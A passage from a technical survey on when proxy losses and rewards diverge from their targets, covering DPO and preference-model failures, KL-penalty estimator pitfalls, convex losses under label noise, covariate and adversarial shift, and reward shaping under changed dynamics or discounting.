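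Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a general test. For any three responses A, B and C, the test adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly when this sum is zero for every triple, apart from a set of triples with probability zero. In the example the sum is 2.2 + 2.2 − 2.2 = 2.2. Similarly, a shaping bonus comes from a potential only if it doesn't accumulate around a loop. Wills and colleagues call the average of the squared sum of log-odds over random triples the *triangle-curl*.

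They then ask how well DPO can predict people's choices. Their measure, *contextual preference accuracy*, is how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. (Unchanged ratios count half.) They prove that

best possible accuracy − accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss)

This is the same square-root bound that logistic loss has in classification. In Wills and colleagues' bound, the excess loss has one part that a larger network can shrink, one that comes from finite data, and one that equals the triangle-curl divided by 24 and does not shrink with a larger network. They also prove that a positive triangle-curl makes some excess loss unavoidable when the preference probabilities and the model's predictions stay away from 0 and 1.

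That excess loss does not necessarily reduce accuracy. If A, B and C are equally common in the example, the triangle-curl is about 1.07, and the bound allows an accuracy loss of 0.30. The best-fitting scores put A 1.63 above B and B 1.63 above C, which predicts agreement of 84%, 84% and 96%. All three predictions favour the right response, so the actual accuracy loss is zero. But in the earlier ranking example from Duchi and colleagues, which also violates the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss put two items in the wrong order.

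High preference accuracy does not guarantee good responses. If training raises the preferred response from 1% to 2% while the other stays at 50%, this counts as a success, but the policy still produces the worse response 25 times as often. Both responses can also lose probability to a third that is worse than either. The curl bounds exclude pairs on which everyone agrees, because their log-odds are infinite. For such a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves probability away from the rejected response, so the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves, for any β.

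### When annotators disagree

The Bradley–Terry model can fail when comparisons come from people who want different things, since a single score per response has to summarize all their preferences. If every pair appears equally often and the scores are unrestricted, minimizing the logistic loss makes each response's predicted win rates against the others add up to the same total as its observed win rates. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the fitted scores rank responses by their average observed win rate. This is the ranking given by the *Borda count*, a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identifies this rule as the one standard preference learning follows when annotators differ in ways that aren't recorded in the model's inputs.

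Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to both B and C. But A's win rates against the other two responses add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and B's add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If we removed C from the comparisons, A would come first.

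Whether B is the wrong answer depends on the target. If the majority values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.9, A has an average value of 6 and B an average of 1. If the majority's value for A is 1.1 instead of 10, A's average falls to 0.66 and B is better. If people choose without error, the comparisons are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can determine which response has the higher average.

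Asking annotators to choose among more than two responses can make the reward model less accurate. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) examined queries in which annotators choose the best of four responses, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 responses were usually shorter and the GPT-4 ones more informative. The standard reward model scored GPT-3.5's responses higher even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's style. The model assumes that adding an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, but similar responses divide the choices of people who prefer that style. If 70% of people want an informative answer and pick among the three at random, each gets about 23% of the choices, and the short answer gets 30%. Xu and colleagues say this flaw is much less pronounced with pairwise comparisons.

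### Whether training follows the stated objective

All of these results assume that training maximizes the stated objective. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from the responses that the policy produces. For each token y, two common estimates are

k1 = log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and k3 = π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The estimators k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence on average, but k3 is never negative and usually varies less. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used k1 to train InstructGPT, and DeepSeek-Math used k3. DeepSeek-Math's training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has since become popular for reasoning models.

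But an unbiased estimate of the penalty can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. Automatic differentiation captures only the first effect when developers add the estimate to the training loss, and training captures only the second when they subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the consequences of adding it to the loss, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares both placements. The table gives the average effect for a single decision and what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models.

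| Estimate | Where developers put it | Penalty that training applies | Observed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | KL(π ‖ π₀), as intended | stable |
| k1 | loss | none, only noise | often unstable |
| k3 | reward | KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π₀ ‖ π) | collapse |
| k3 | loss | KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse | stable |

The third row helps explain the collapse. KL(π₀ ‖ π) grows without limit as the policy stops producing a response that the reference policy produces. Subtracting it therefore rewards the policy for dropping responses, and no optimum exists.

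GRPO uses the combination in the last row. The reversed penalty has a different optimum, which Tang and Munos give as βπ₀(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the toy problem with β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 at this optimum, compared with 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 at the intended one. The gap widens as β falls. With β = 0.1, the probability of C, the worst outcome, is about one in ten trillion at the intended optimum but about 1% at the reversed one. The regret identity and the ε²/(2β) bound do not apply to the reversed penalty.

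Putting the penalty in the loss has a further flaw when responses are considered as a whole, because it ignores how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. Tang and Munos conclude that k3 in the loss therefore doesn't follow the gradient of any standard divergence between complete responses. Kezhao Liu suggests that developers made this mistake because they chose a formula for how well it estimates the KL divergence and overlooked its role as a loss.

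This matters more in practice when the policy moves further from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, and the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar rewards for the same KL divergence. The policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of the divergence nearly agree. They then trained the smaller model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence as the only objective. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, but k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

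Shah and colleagues found larger differences when they trained two models on mathematics problems with β = 0.05. Compared with k3 in the loss, k1 in the reward improved the scores of Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training topic. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. These scores measure correct answers rather than the penalized objective. The two penalties can differ in strength at the same β, and a larger β lowered the scores under both. Part of the advantage of k1 in the reward may therefore come from a weaker penalty.

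Training often uses responses from a slightly older version of the policy, which introduces another error. The penalty should then weight each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. GRPO omits this weight, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out, so its gradient generally doesn't match the intended objective. None of the four combinations in the table has the right gradient in this setting, although Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty. DPO avoids these problems because the penalty enters its loss through the closed-form optimum, so training doesn't need to estimate a KL divergence.

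## Counterexamples from limited model capacity

The calibration theorem and the derivation of DPO both assume that the model can choose the best score or probability for each input separately. Most real models, like the linear spam filter described earlier, can't do this, so training has to compromise across inputs. The best compromise under the proxy may be a bad one under the target, even if the proxy and the target have the same best prediction for every input.

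### Label noise and linear classifiers

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that this can happen on very easy classification problems, where a linear classifier could separate the data perfectly before a random fraction of the training labels was flipped. Their theorem covers every *convex potential*, which is a convex, continuously differentiable loss that never rises as the margin grows, has a negative slope at zero margin and approaches zero for large margins. All convex potentials are calibrated, and they include the exponential and logistic losses but not the hinge loss, which has a kink.

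For any convex potential and any noise rate strictly between 0 and ½, there is a separable problem on which the linear classifier with the lowest loss on the noisy labels gets half of the clean labels wrong, which is no better than random guessing.

The data are four examples, all labelled +1. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is small. A linear classifier gives the point (x₁, x₂) the score ax₁ + bx₂, so any classifier with a > 0 and b = 0 gets all four right. Suppose γ is 0.02, 10% of the labels at each point are flipped, and we minimize the logistic loss.

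| Point | Number of examples | Best score if each point had its own | Score from the best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | 2.20 | −0.14 |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | 2.20 | 0.98 |

The best linear fit has a ≈ 2.45 and b ≈ 9.3, and it misclassifies both examples at (0.02, −0.02). The flipped labels at (1, 0) keep a small, because a high score there gives each flipped label a large loss. At the other points, a = 2.45 adds only 0.05 to the score. Increasing b by 1 adds 0.10 to the score at (0.02, 0.10) and subtracts 0.02 from the score of each example at (0.02, −0.02). Raising b therefore keeps lowering the total loss until well after those two scores have become negative. Without noise, a could grow without bound and raise all four scores together.

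The average noisy loss of this fit is 0.561, while every linear classifier that gets all four points right has a loss of at least 0.574, so longer training would not help. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) gives a similar explanation and adds that the exponential loss is much more vulnerable to flipped labels than the logistic loss. When a flipped label has a large negative margin, the exponential loss grows exponentially with the size of the margin, while the logistic loss grows only linearly.

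The data set in the theorem depends on the loss and the noise rate. With γ = 0.1, the logistic fit in the example classifies every point correctly. It also does so at γ = 0.02 if only 1% of the labels are flipped, but it fails again at that noise rate when γ is reduced to 0.001. So every convex potential fails on some noisy data sets but may work on others.

One response is to replace the loss with the "unhinged" loss, 1 − u, which van Rooyen and colleagues proposed in 2015. Here u is the margin, and the loss is a straight line that goes below zero when u exceeds 1. If we limit the length of the weight vector, the best weights point in the same direction as the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. Randomly flipping labels shortens this average without changing its direction, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

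However, *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows that the unhinged loss can fail without any noise. A quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter is near (0.05, 1) and half is at (0.05, −0.10), again all with the label +1. The average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the points at (0.05, −0.10) a negative score, so half the data is misclassified. Noise doesn't make this result worse, but only because it is already as bad as guessing. The paper adds that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

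### Richer models

A model that can set the score for each input freely avoids the original problem. If an email is spam with probability 0.8 and 10% of labels are flipped at random, it is labelled spam with probability 0.74. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) notes that random flips at any rate below ½ always leave this probability on the same side of ½, so the calibration theorem still gives the right sign at every input.

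Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear model causes the failure in Long and Servedio's result. They designed a boosting algorithm, which builds a classifier by adding up many weak ones, for several model classes. With a convex loss, it learns the best predictor on Long and Servedio's data at any noise level when it uses decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, but it can still fail with linear classifiers. Long and Servedio had noted in 2010 that boosters based on branching programs can tolerate this noise.

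This reply is convincing for these data, since a small decision tree can give each of the three points its own score. But Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover the whole domain, so their result doesn't show whether a richer model would memorize the flipped labels in a finite sample. The linear class also already contains a perfect classifier, and minimizing the number of errors on the noisy labels would find it, with an error rate of 10% instead of 50%. The failure therefore requires both the linear model and the convex loss. Mansour and colleagues likewise say that attributing it to the model alone would go too far.

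### Guarantees for a particular model class

Researchers call the model class H, for "hypothesis set". A surrogate loss is *H-consistent* if classifiers in H that approach the lowest surrogate loss in H also approach the lowest error rate in H. An *H-consistency bound* says how much error a given surrogate regret allows:

error regret + error gap ≤ Γ(surrogate regret + surrogate gap)

Both regrets are relative to the best classifier in H, and Γ is a nondecreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. The two minimizability gaps are the extra average loss from having to use one classifier in H for all inputs. Without that restriction, both gaps are zero and the bound reduces to the usual one for calibrated losses.

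In the example with 10% noise, the lowest logistic loss is 0.561 for one linear classifier and 0.325 if we can choose a different one for each point, so the surrogate gap is 0.236. The lowest error rate is 0.1 in both cases, so its gap is zero. Because the surrogate gap is positive, the bound with Γ(t) = √(2t) allows the classifier with the lowest surrogate loss to have an error regret of up to √(2 × 0.236), or about 0.69. Its actual regret on the noisy labels is 0.4.

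H-consistency bounds can also give a guarantee where the usual bound gives almost none. Suppose each email is either certainly spam or certainly legitimate, and a filter can give each email any score between −1 and 1. The lowest logistic loss it can reach is about 0.31, while unlimited scores could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The usual bound is computed from a surrogate regret of 0.31, so it allows even the filter with the lowest loss an error regret of up to 0.79. The minimizability gap is zero because the same filter can reach 0.31 on every email, so the H-consistency bound guarantees that this filter makes no errors. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) states that, in general, the gap is never larger than the surrogate loss's approximation error (here 0.31) and can be strictly smaller.

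The gap depends on the data distribution, and Zhong says that we cannot hope to estimate or minimize it. Zhong also cites 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio on restricted classes, in which some losses that were consistent only for their own class did significantly better than one that was consistent for all functions. Calibration is therefore not necessary for good results with a limited model, and the noise example shows that it isn't sufficient either.

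### Two responses with almost equal scores

For some losses and model classes, every H-consistency bound is useless. Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this is true of the losses used to train reward models and DPO policies when the model is a neural network. The bounds are meant to limit the ranking error, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the worse of two responses.

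The result requires three assumptions about the model class. The class contains a model that scores all responses equally. For any single pair of responses, it contains a model that ranks them correctly. For every ε > 0, there is a pair of responses to the same prompt that every model in the class scores within ε of each other; near-synonyms are the intended example. Under these assumptions, any H-consistency bound that holds for all data distributions, with Γ continuous at zero, has Γ(t) ≥ 1 for every t. Such a bound is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

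The proof needs only one pair:

1. Let the data consist of a single pair whose scores can differ by at most ε, and suppose that everyone prefers the second response.
2. The lowest possible logistic loss is at least log(1 + e^−ε), and the model that scores both responses equally has a loss of log 2. For ε = 0.01, the difference is at most about 0.005.
3. The equal-scoring model still gets the pair wrong, since by convention a tie counts as a preference for the first response. Its ranking regret is 1.
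4. Both minimizability gaps are zero, because there is only one input. As ε shrinks, the surrogate regret goes to zero and the ranking regret stays at 1.

The convention about ties is not essential if the class also contains models that score the first response very slightly higher.

This result is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. In the proof, only the regret goes to zero, while the loss stays near log 2, or 0.69. A logistic loss close to zero does guarantee a good ranking, because every misranked pair contributes at least log 2. For example, an average loss of 0.05 allows at most about 7% of pairs to be in the wrong order.

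The theorem also takes the worst case over distributions and uses a new pair for each ε. On each pair, the model with the lowest loss ranks the responses correctly. The theorem rules out a single guarantee for nearly optimal models that covers all data sets.

Its assumptions may not fit language models. A finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many pairs of responses. If the class can rank each pair correctly, whichever response people prefer, then each pair has some largest achievable score difference, and the smallest of these is above zero. The third assumption then fails for any ε below that smallest difference. A bound could still be very weak if the difference is tiny, but it would not have to be vacuous.

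Mohri and Zhong also prove a positive result for finite data. If the comparisons never conflict, and the model can rank all of them correctly and scale up its scores without limit, then driving the DPO loss to zero removes every ranking error. The result does not cover annotators who disagree or pairs outside the data set.

Mohri and Zhong address this with a margin. If every model in the class separated every pair by at least γ, the ranking regret would be at most the DPO regret divided by βγ, ignoring the gaps. But a neural network's scores change continuously, so if people prefer one response for some prompts and the other for others, the score difference has to pass through zero somewhere in between. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin in the loss by replacing the score difference u with u − γ, which adds a term to the bound for how far the model class falls short of the margin.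 In the one-pair example with ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and β = 1, that term is about 0.994, so the new bound is almost as uninformative as the old one.

A variant called SA-DPO uses a larger margin for pairs whose responses differ more in meaning. SimPO, an earlier method, uses a fixed margin. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large preference data set, and measured how many test pairs each method ranked correctly.

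| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| The most similar 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, a ranking model ranked SA-DPO's answers above DPO's 58.5% of the time. These gains suggest that margins are useful, but they don't show that the theorem explains DPO's errors. Mohri and Zhong say that SA-DPO does better on a test of 100 nearly identical pairs because it relaxes the margin for synonyms. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the test, because standard DPO has no margin to relax and SA-DPO separated the synonyms by more than DPO did (6.32 compared with 1.70).

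Mohri and Zhong also recommend steeper losses for models whose scores have a limited range. A cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)³, reached 99.7% accuracy on human comparisons with a required margin of 1, compared with 71.6% for the DPO loss. However, the cubic hinge is a convex potential, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it. Freund's reasoning also implies that a loss that grows this fast is more vulnerable to mislabelled comparisons than the logistic loss.

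### DPO with a one-parameter policy

The one-pair proof relies on a model that has not quite reached the minimum loss. Gopalan and colleagues found an example in which DPO fails even at the minimum, with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

There are three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, which we can call best, middle and worst. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are in the ratio

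best : middle : worst = e^−θ : e^θ : 1

The reference policy has θ = 0, so it chooses each response a third of the time and has a mean reward of 1. A negative θ makes the best response more likely and the middle one less likely, and a positive θ does the opposite. Some policies in this class are better than the reference policy, but none raises the probabilities of both the best and middle responses relative to the worst one.

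DPO reads a reward from the policy's log-ratios. With β = 1, the reward differences implied by θ are:

| Comparison | True difference | Difference implied by θ | θ that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle over worst | 1 | θ | 1 |
| Best over worst | 2 | −θ | −2 |
| Best over middle | 1 | −2θ | −0.5 |

No θ matches all three, so the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose 50 of every 60 comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, and the other two pairs have five each. The DPO loss is then lowest at θ = 0.40, which makes the best response the least likely of the three and lowers the mean reward from 1 to about 0.895.

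| Training | θ | Probability of the best response | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.895 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either data set | −0.50 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Exact RLHF | −1.00 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection. The rewards this policy class can express form a line in the three-dimensional space of possible rewards, and the true rewards are not on it. Minimizing the DPO loss finds the point on the line whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, as measured by the KL divergence between the two for each pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs. If the true rewards were on the line, the minimum divergence would be zero for every pair and the weights would not matter. They also point out that the reference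 policy gives every response a probability of one third, so poor coverage does not explain the failure.

Exact RLHF avoids this failure by fitting the reward separately. A reward model with a free score for each response learns the differences between 2, 1 and 0 whatever the mix of comparisons. Training then picks the θ with the highest penalized reward. The reference policy is one of the options, with a mean reward of 1 and no penalty, so the chosen policy's penalized reward must be at least 1, and its mean reward must be too. The same argument holds for any policy class that contains the reference policy, as long as the reward model is accurate and training finds the best policy in the class.

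Gopalan and colleagues look more closely at RLHF when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. A small change in θ moves probability between the best and middle responses and hardly affects the worst one, so the optimal θ depends only on the difference between the best and middle rewards. Rewards of (2, 1, 0), (2, 1, 50) and (0.5, −0.5, 0) all lead to the same policy. A restricted policy can change in fewer ways, so more changes to the reward are harmless than with an unrestricted policy, where the only harmless change was adding a constant for each prompt.

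AuxDPO, the paper's modified version of DPO, uses this freedom by adding an adjustable offset to each response's score in the DPO loss. It allows only offsets that do not change the local RLHF optimum. In the example, the best and middle responses must have the same offset. With θ = −0.5, the policy's implied rewards are (0.5, −0.5, 0), and an offset of 1.5 for the first two gives exactly (2, 1, 0). All the comparisons now fit perfectly, and their proportions no longer affect the result. At β = 1 the policy still moves too far for the local approximation to be accurate, so AuxDPO's mean reward is below that of exact RLHF.

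For language models, AuxDPO learns one offset for each response in the training data and enforces the restriction approximately. Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model scored 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro's own questions, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues also found that AuxDPO did better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it.

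These improvements are large, but their cause is uncertain. A fully trained 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than there are training comparisons, so unlike the one-parameter policy, it could probably fit almost all of them. The offsets may help in another way, such as by absorbing part of the training signal.

### Guarantees that hold for every policy class

Potential-based shaping doesn't have this problem, because it changes every policy's return by the same constant. In RLHF, adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt is safe for the same reason, with or without a KL penalty.

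Limited capacity invalidates some bounds on the effect of reward errors but not others. If the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every response, its average for any policy is off by at most ε, so the 2ε bound on regret holds for any policy class. The ε²/(2β) bound relies on the formula for the unrestricted optimum, so it can fail when the class is restricted. Suppose the only available policies are "always A" and "always B", and the reference policy chooses each response half the time. Both policies have the same penalty. If A's true reward is 0.19 higher than B's, but the learned reward is 0.1 too low for A and 0.1 too high for B, training picks "always B". With β = 0.05, the ε²/(2β) bound would be 0.1, but the regret is 0.19.

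Restricting the policy class can also make a proxy safer, because some proxies that are never misleading on a finite set of policies become misleading when the agent can randomize freely.

Shaping is guaranteed to preserve which policy has the highest return, but many algorithms look for that policy by estimating the value of each action. If the value estimates are limited, the agent can choose the wrong action even when the policy class is unrestricted. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and the task ends, with a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The agent estimates the left button's value with a learned number w, and its estimate for the right button is fixed at 0. Without shaping, it learns w = 1 and presses left. Shaping with a potential of 2 at the start and 0 at the end changes the rewards to −1 and −2. Left is still better, but the agent now learns w = −1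 while its estimate for the right button stays at 0, so it presses right.

Adding one more adjustable number to both estimates would fix this, and most neural networks have one. In larger tasks, the potential varies from state to state, so the network also has to fit that variation.

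## Counterexamples from changed inputs, dynamics or discounting

When a model can't give every input its own best score, training favours the inputs that occur most often. This compromise may be poor if other inputs are more common when people use the model. Similarly, many changes to a reward function that provably preserve the best policy do so only for particular dynamics or a particular discount factor.

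### Different input frequencies

*Covariate shift* changes how often each input occurs but not the probability of each label given the input. Suppose there are two inputs, and input 1 is positive 90% of the time and input 2 only 20%. A classifier that can treat them separately should predict positive for input 1 and negative for input 2, however common each is. The proof for calibrated losses works one input at a time, so a calibrated loss leads to this classifier from any mix that contains both inputs.

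Now suppose that the model can only make the same prediction for both.

| Classifier | Error rate when 80% of inputs are input 1 | Error rate when 20% are input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 12% | 18% |
| Always positive | 24% | 66% |
| Always negative | 76% | 34% |

Training on the first mix selects "always positive", which is wrong on 66% of the second mix, almost twice as often as "always negative". More training data from the first mix would not help.

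The standard remedy is to weight each training example by its input's frequency in use divided by that input's frequency in training. Here the weights are 0.25 for input 1 and 4 for input 2. The weighted training loss then matches the average loss on the new mix, and "always negative" has the lowest loss.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows when these weights are worth using. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the training labels most probable, which for a logistic model means minimizing the logistic loss. Maximum likelihood without weights is minimax optimal if the model class contains the true label probabilities, there is enough data and some smoothness conditions hold. This means that no other method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

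The shift still makes learning slower. In one of the paper's examples, a linear regression with d features, the training inputs are centred on zero with a variance of 1 per feature. If the new inputs have the same variance but are centred a distance a from zero, the excess loss is proportional to (a² + d)/n for n training examples. With 10 features and a distance of 10, the excess loss is eleven times what it would be without the shift.

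Weighting can make the estimate less accurate. If both inputs in the table were positive equally often, a model with a single probability for both could match the true probabilities exactly. Weights of 0.25 and 4 would then make the estimate depend mostly on the rare input, and it would take 3.25 times as much data to reach the same accuracy as without weights.

When the model is misspecified, plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer, as it does in the table. Ge and colleagues prove that weighted maximum likelihood converges to the best available model, as long as no input is too many times more common in use than in training. Weighting cannot correct for inputs that occur in use but never appear in training.

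They argue that modern models are so expressive that most problems are close to realizable. This is plausible, but their guarantee also requires far more examples than parameters. For logistic regression, their proof requires a number of examples that grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, although they concede this may be more than necessary. They also cite a proof that unweighted training is suboptimal for some models without a fixed number of parameters.

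### Inputs that an adversary can alter

An adversary may also alter inputs to cause mistakes. Suppose the adversary can move each input by a distance of up to 0.1. If a linear classifier's weight vector has length 1, this changes its score by at most 0.1, so the adversary can cause an error whenever the margin is 0.1 or less. The target is now the error rate after these changes.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex margin loss φ is calibrated for this target with such linear classifiers. An input that is positive exactly half the time shows why. At a score of 0, the adversary can cause an error whatever the label, while a score of 0.5 is wrong only half the time, even with the adversary. But the average loss at this input is ½[φ(s) + φ(−s)], which is convex and symmetric in the score s, so it is minimized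 at s = 0, one of the worst possible scores.

The same thing happens when the labels are nearly even. For an input that is positive 52% of the time, the best logistic score is 0.08. The adversary always succeeds at that score, while any score above 0.1 would have an error rate of 48%. Training on the altered inputs doesn't fix this. For a linear classifier, it replaces each margin u with u − 0.1, and the loss is still convex.

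Some nonconvex losses do work, such as the S-shaped loss 1/(1 + e^(u−1)). Its average at an evenly split input is 0.73 for a score of 0 and 0.69 for a score of 1, so the score out of the adversary's reach has the lower loss. In an illustration by Bao and colleagues, the best linear classifier under a nonconvex loss left 1.2% of the data within the adversary's reach, compared with 10.4% under a hinge loss. The hinge classifier, however, made fewer errors on unaltered data.

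Convex losses can also be calibrated if every input's label is predictable enough. For example, if an input is positive at least 60% of the time, its best logistic score is at least 0.41. However, calibration guarantees less here than for an unrestricted classifier. A corrected version of the paper withdrew the claim that calibration always makes the target regret go to zero when the surrogate regret does, because that argument requires the score at every input to be chosen freely.

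*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) gives an exact condition for unrestricted classifiers trained on the worst altered inputs. A surrogate loss φ is consistent for every data distribution if and only if its lowest average loss on an input with two equally likely labels is strictly below φ(0). Every convex loss fails this condition because the two values are equal.

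This failure may be uncommon in practice. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that earlier counterexamples relied on a single, atypical distribution. That paper and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) link the failure of convex losses to whether the best robust classifier for the data is unique, in a suitable sense.

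### Actions that lead somewhere new

In reinforcement learning, the dynamics can change too. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left, which leads to its charger, or right, which leads to a staircase. The designer wants it to reach the charger, so the target reward is 1 for arriving there. The proxy reward is 1 for turning left. In the original building, every policy has the same value under both rewards, so training there cannot reveal a difference.

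Then the robot moves to a building where the two destinations are swapped.

| Action | Reward for reaching the charger, old building | Reward for turning left, old building | Reward for reaching the charger, new building | Reward for turning left, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rewritten reward now makes the worst action look best. The rewrite is a next-state redistribution, which preserves expected rewards only under the dynamics it was made for. The two rewards differ only for moves that never happened in the old building, such as turning left and arriving at the staircase.

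Potential-based shaping avoids this problem if the bonus is calculated from the state that the agent actually reaches, because the bonuses along a run then cancel under any dynamics. Suppose instead that the charger has a potential of 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and a programmer hard-codes the arrival bonus of 4.5 as a reward for turning left. In the new building, the robot gains 4.5 for going to the staircase, and no later penalty cancels it. If it goes to the charger, it gets no bonus for arriving but still loses 5 when it leaves.

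Skalse and Abate showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping and positive scaling change all returns from a given starting state in the same linear way. Both therefore preserve optimal behaviour under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

### A different discount factor

A shaping bonus contains the discount factor, so it has to match the one that the agent uses. If we build the bonus for 0.9 and train with 0.5, it splits into two parts:

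0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.4Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is correct shaping for a discount of 0.5 and cancels as usual. The rest is a plain bonus of 0.4 times the next state's potential, which the agent collects on every transition.

In the earlier waypoint task, an agent at S moves to W and then either returns to S or enters a goal worth 1. With a potential of 5 at W and 0 elsewhere, the leftover bonus is 2 for each arrival at W. At a discount of 0.5, going straight to the goal is worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Moving between S and W forever is worth 2 + 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.0625 + …, or about 2.67, so the optimal agent never enters the goal.

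A small mismatch between discount factors can change the optimal policy if the potential is large. If the bonus is built for a discount of 0.9 and the actual discount is 0.89, the leftover is only 0.01 times the potential, but shuttling becomes the best policy once the potential of W exceeds about 23. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to find out afterwards which one produced a given policy.

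### What one environment can't reveal

These examples matter for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers an expert's reward from the expert's behaviour. A major reason to learn the reward instead of copying the expert's actions is to reuse it where the right actions are different. But someone who saw an expert robot turn left in the old building could not tell whether it was rewarded for reaching the charger or for turning left.

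Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity affects any method that can't detect next-state redistribution, including methods that assume the expert is optimal and those that assume either of two common kinds of noisy behaviour. If the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, the expert's behaviour does not determine which policies are optimal under the new dynamics. Some rewards that fit the behaviour are as far apart as possible in STARC distance. The same holds for any change of discount factor if the method can't detect potential-based shaping and the agent's actions have some effect on which state it reaches next.

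The theorems rule out any guarantee that a reward learned on a slippery floor will be even roughly right on a slightly less slippery one. In the earlier two-button example, the extra rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 cancelled because both next states were equally likely. If one button's probabilities became 51% and 49%, its expected reward would rise by 20, far more than the difference of 1 that should decide between the buttons.

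The program can also assume the wrong dynamics or discount factor for the environment in which it observed the expert. Skalse and Abate show that even a slight error in either can make the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true reward nearly half the maximum or more, which they consider very large.

These results all cover the worst case over every possible reward. A program biased toward simple rewards might seldom choose one with huge offsetting terms, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a guarantee may be possible if the true reward is probably simple. A bias toward simplicity would help in the slippery floor example but not in the junction example, where "reach the charger" and "turn left" are both simple.

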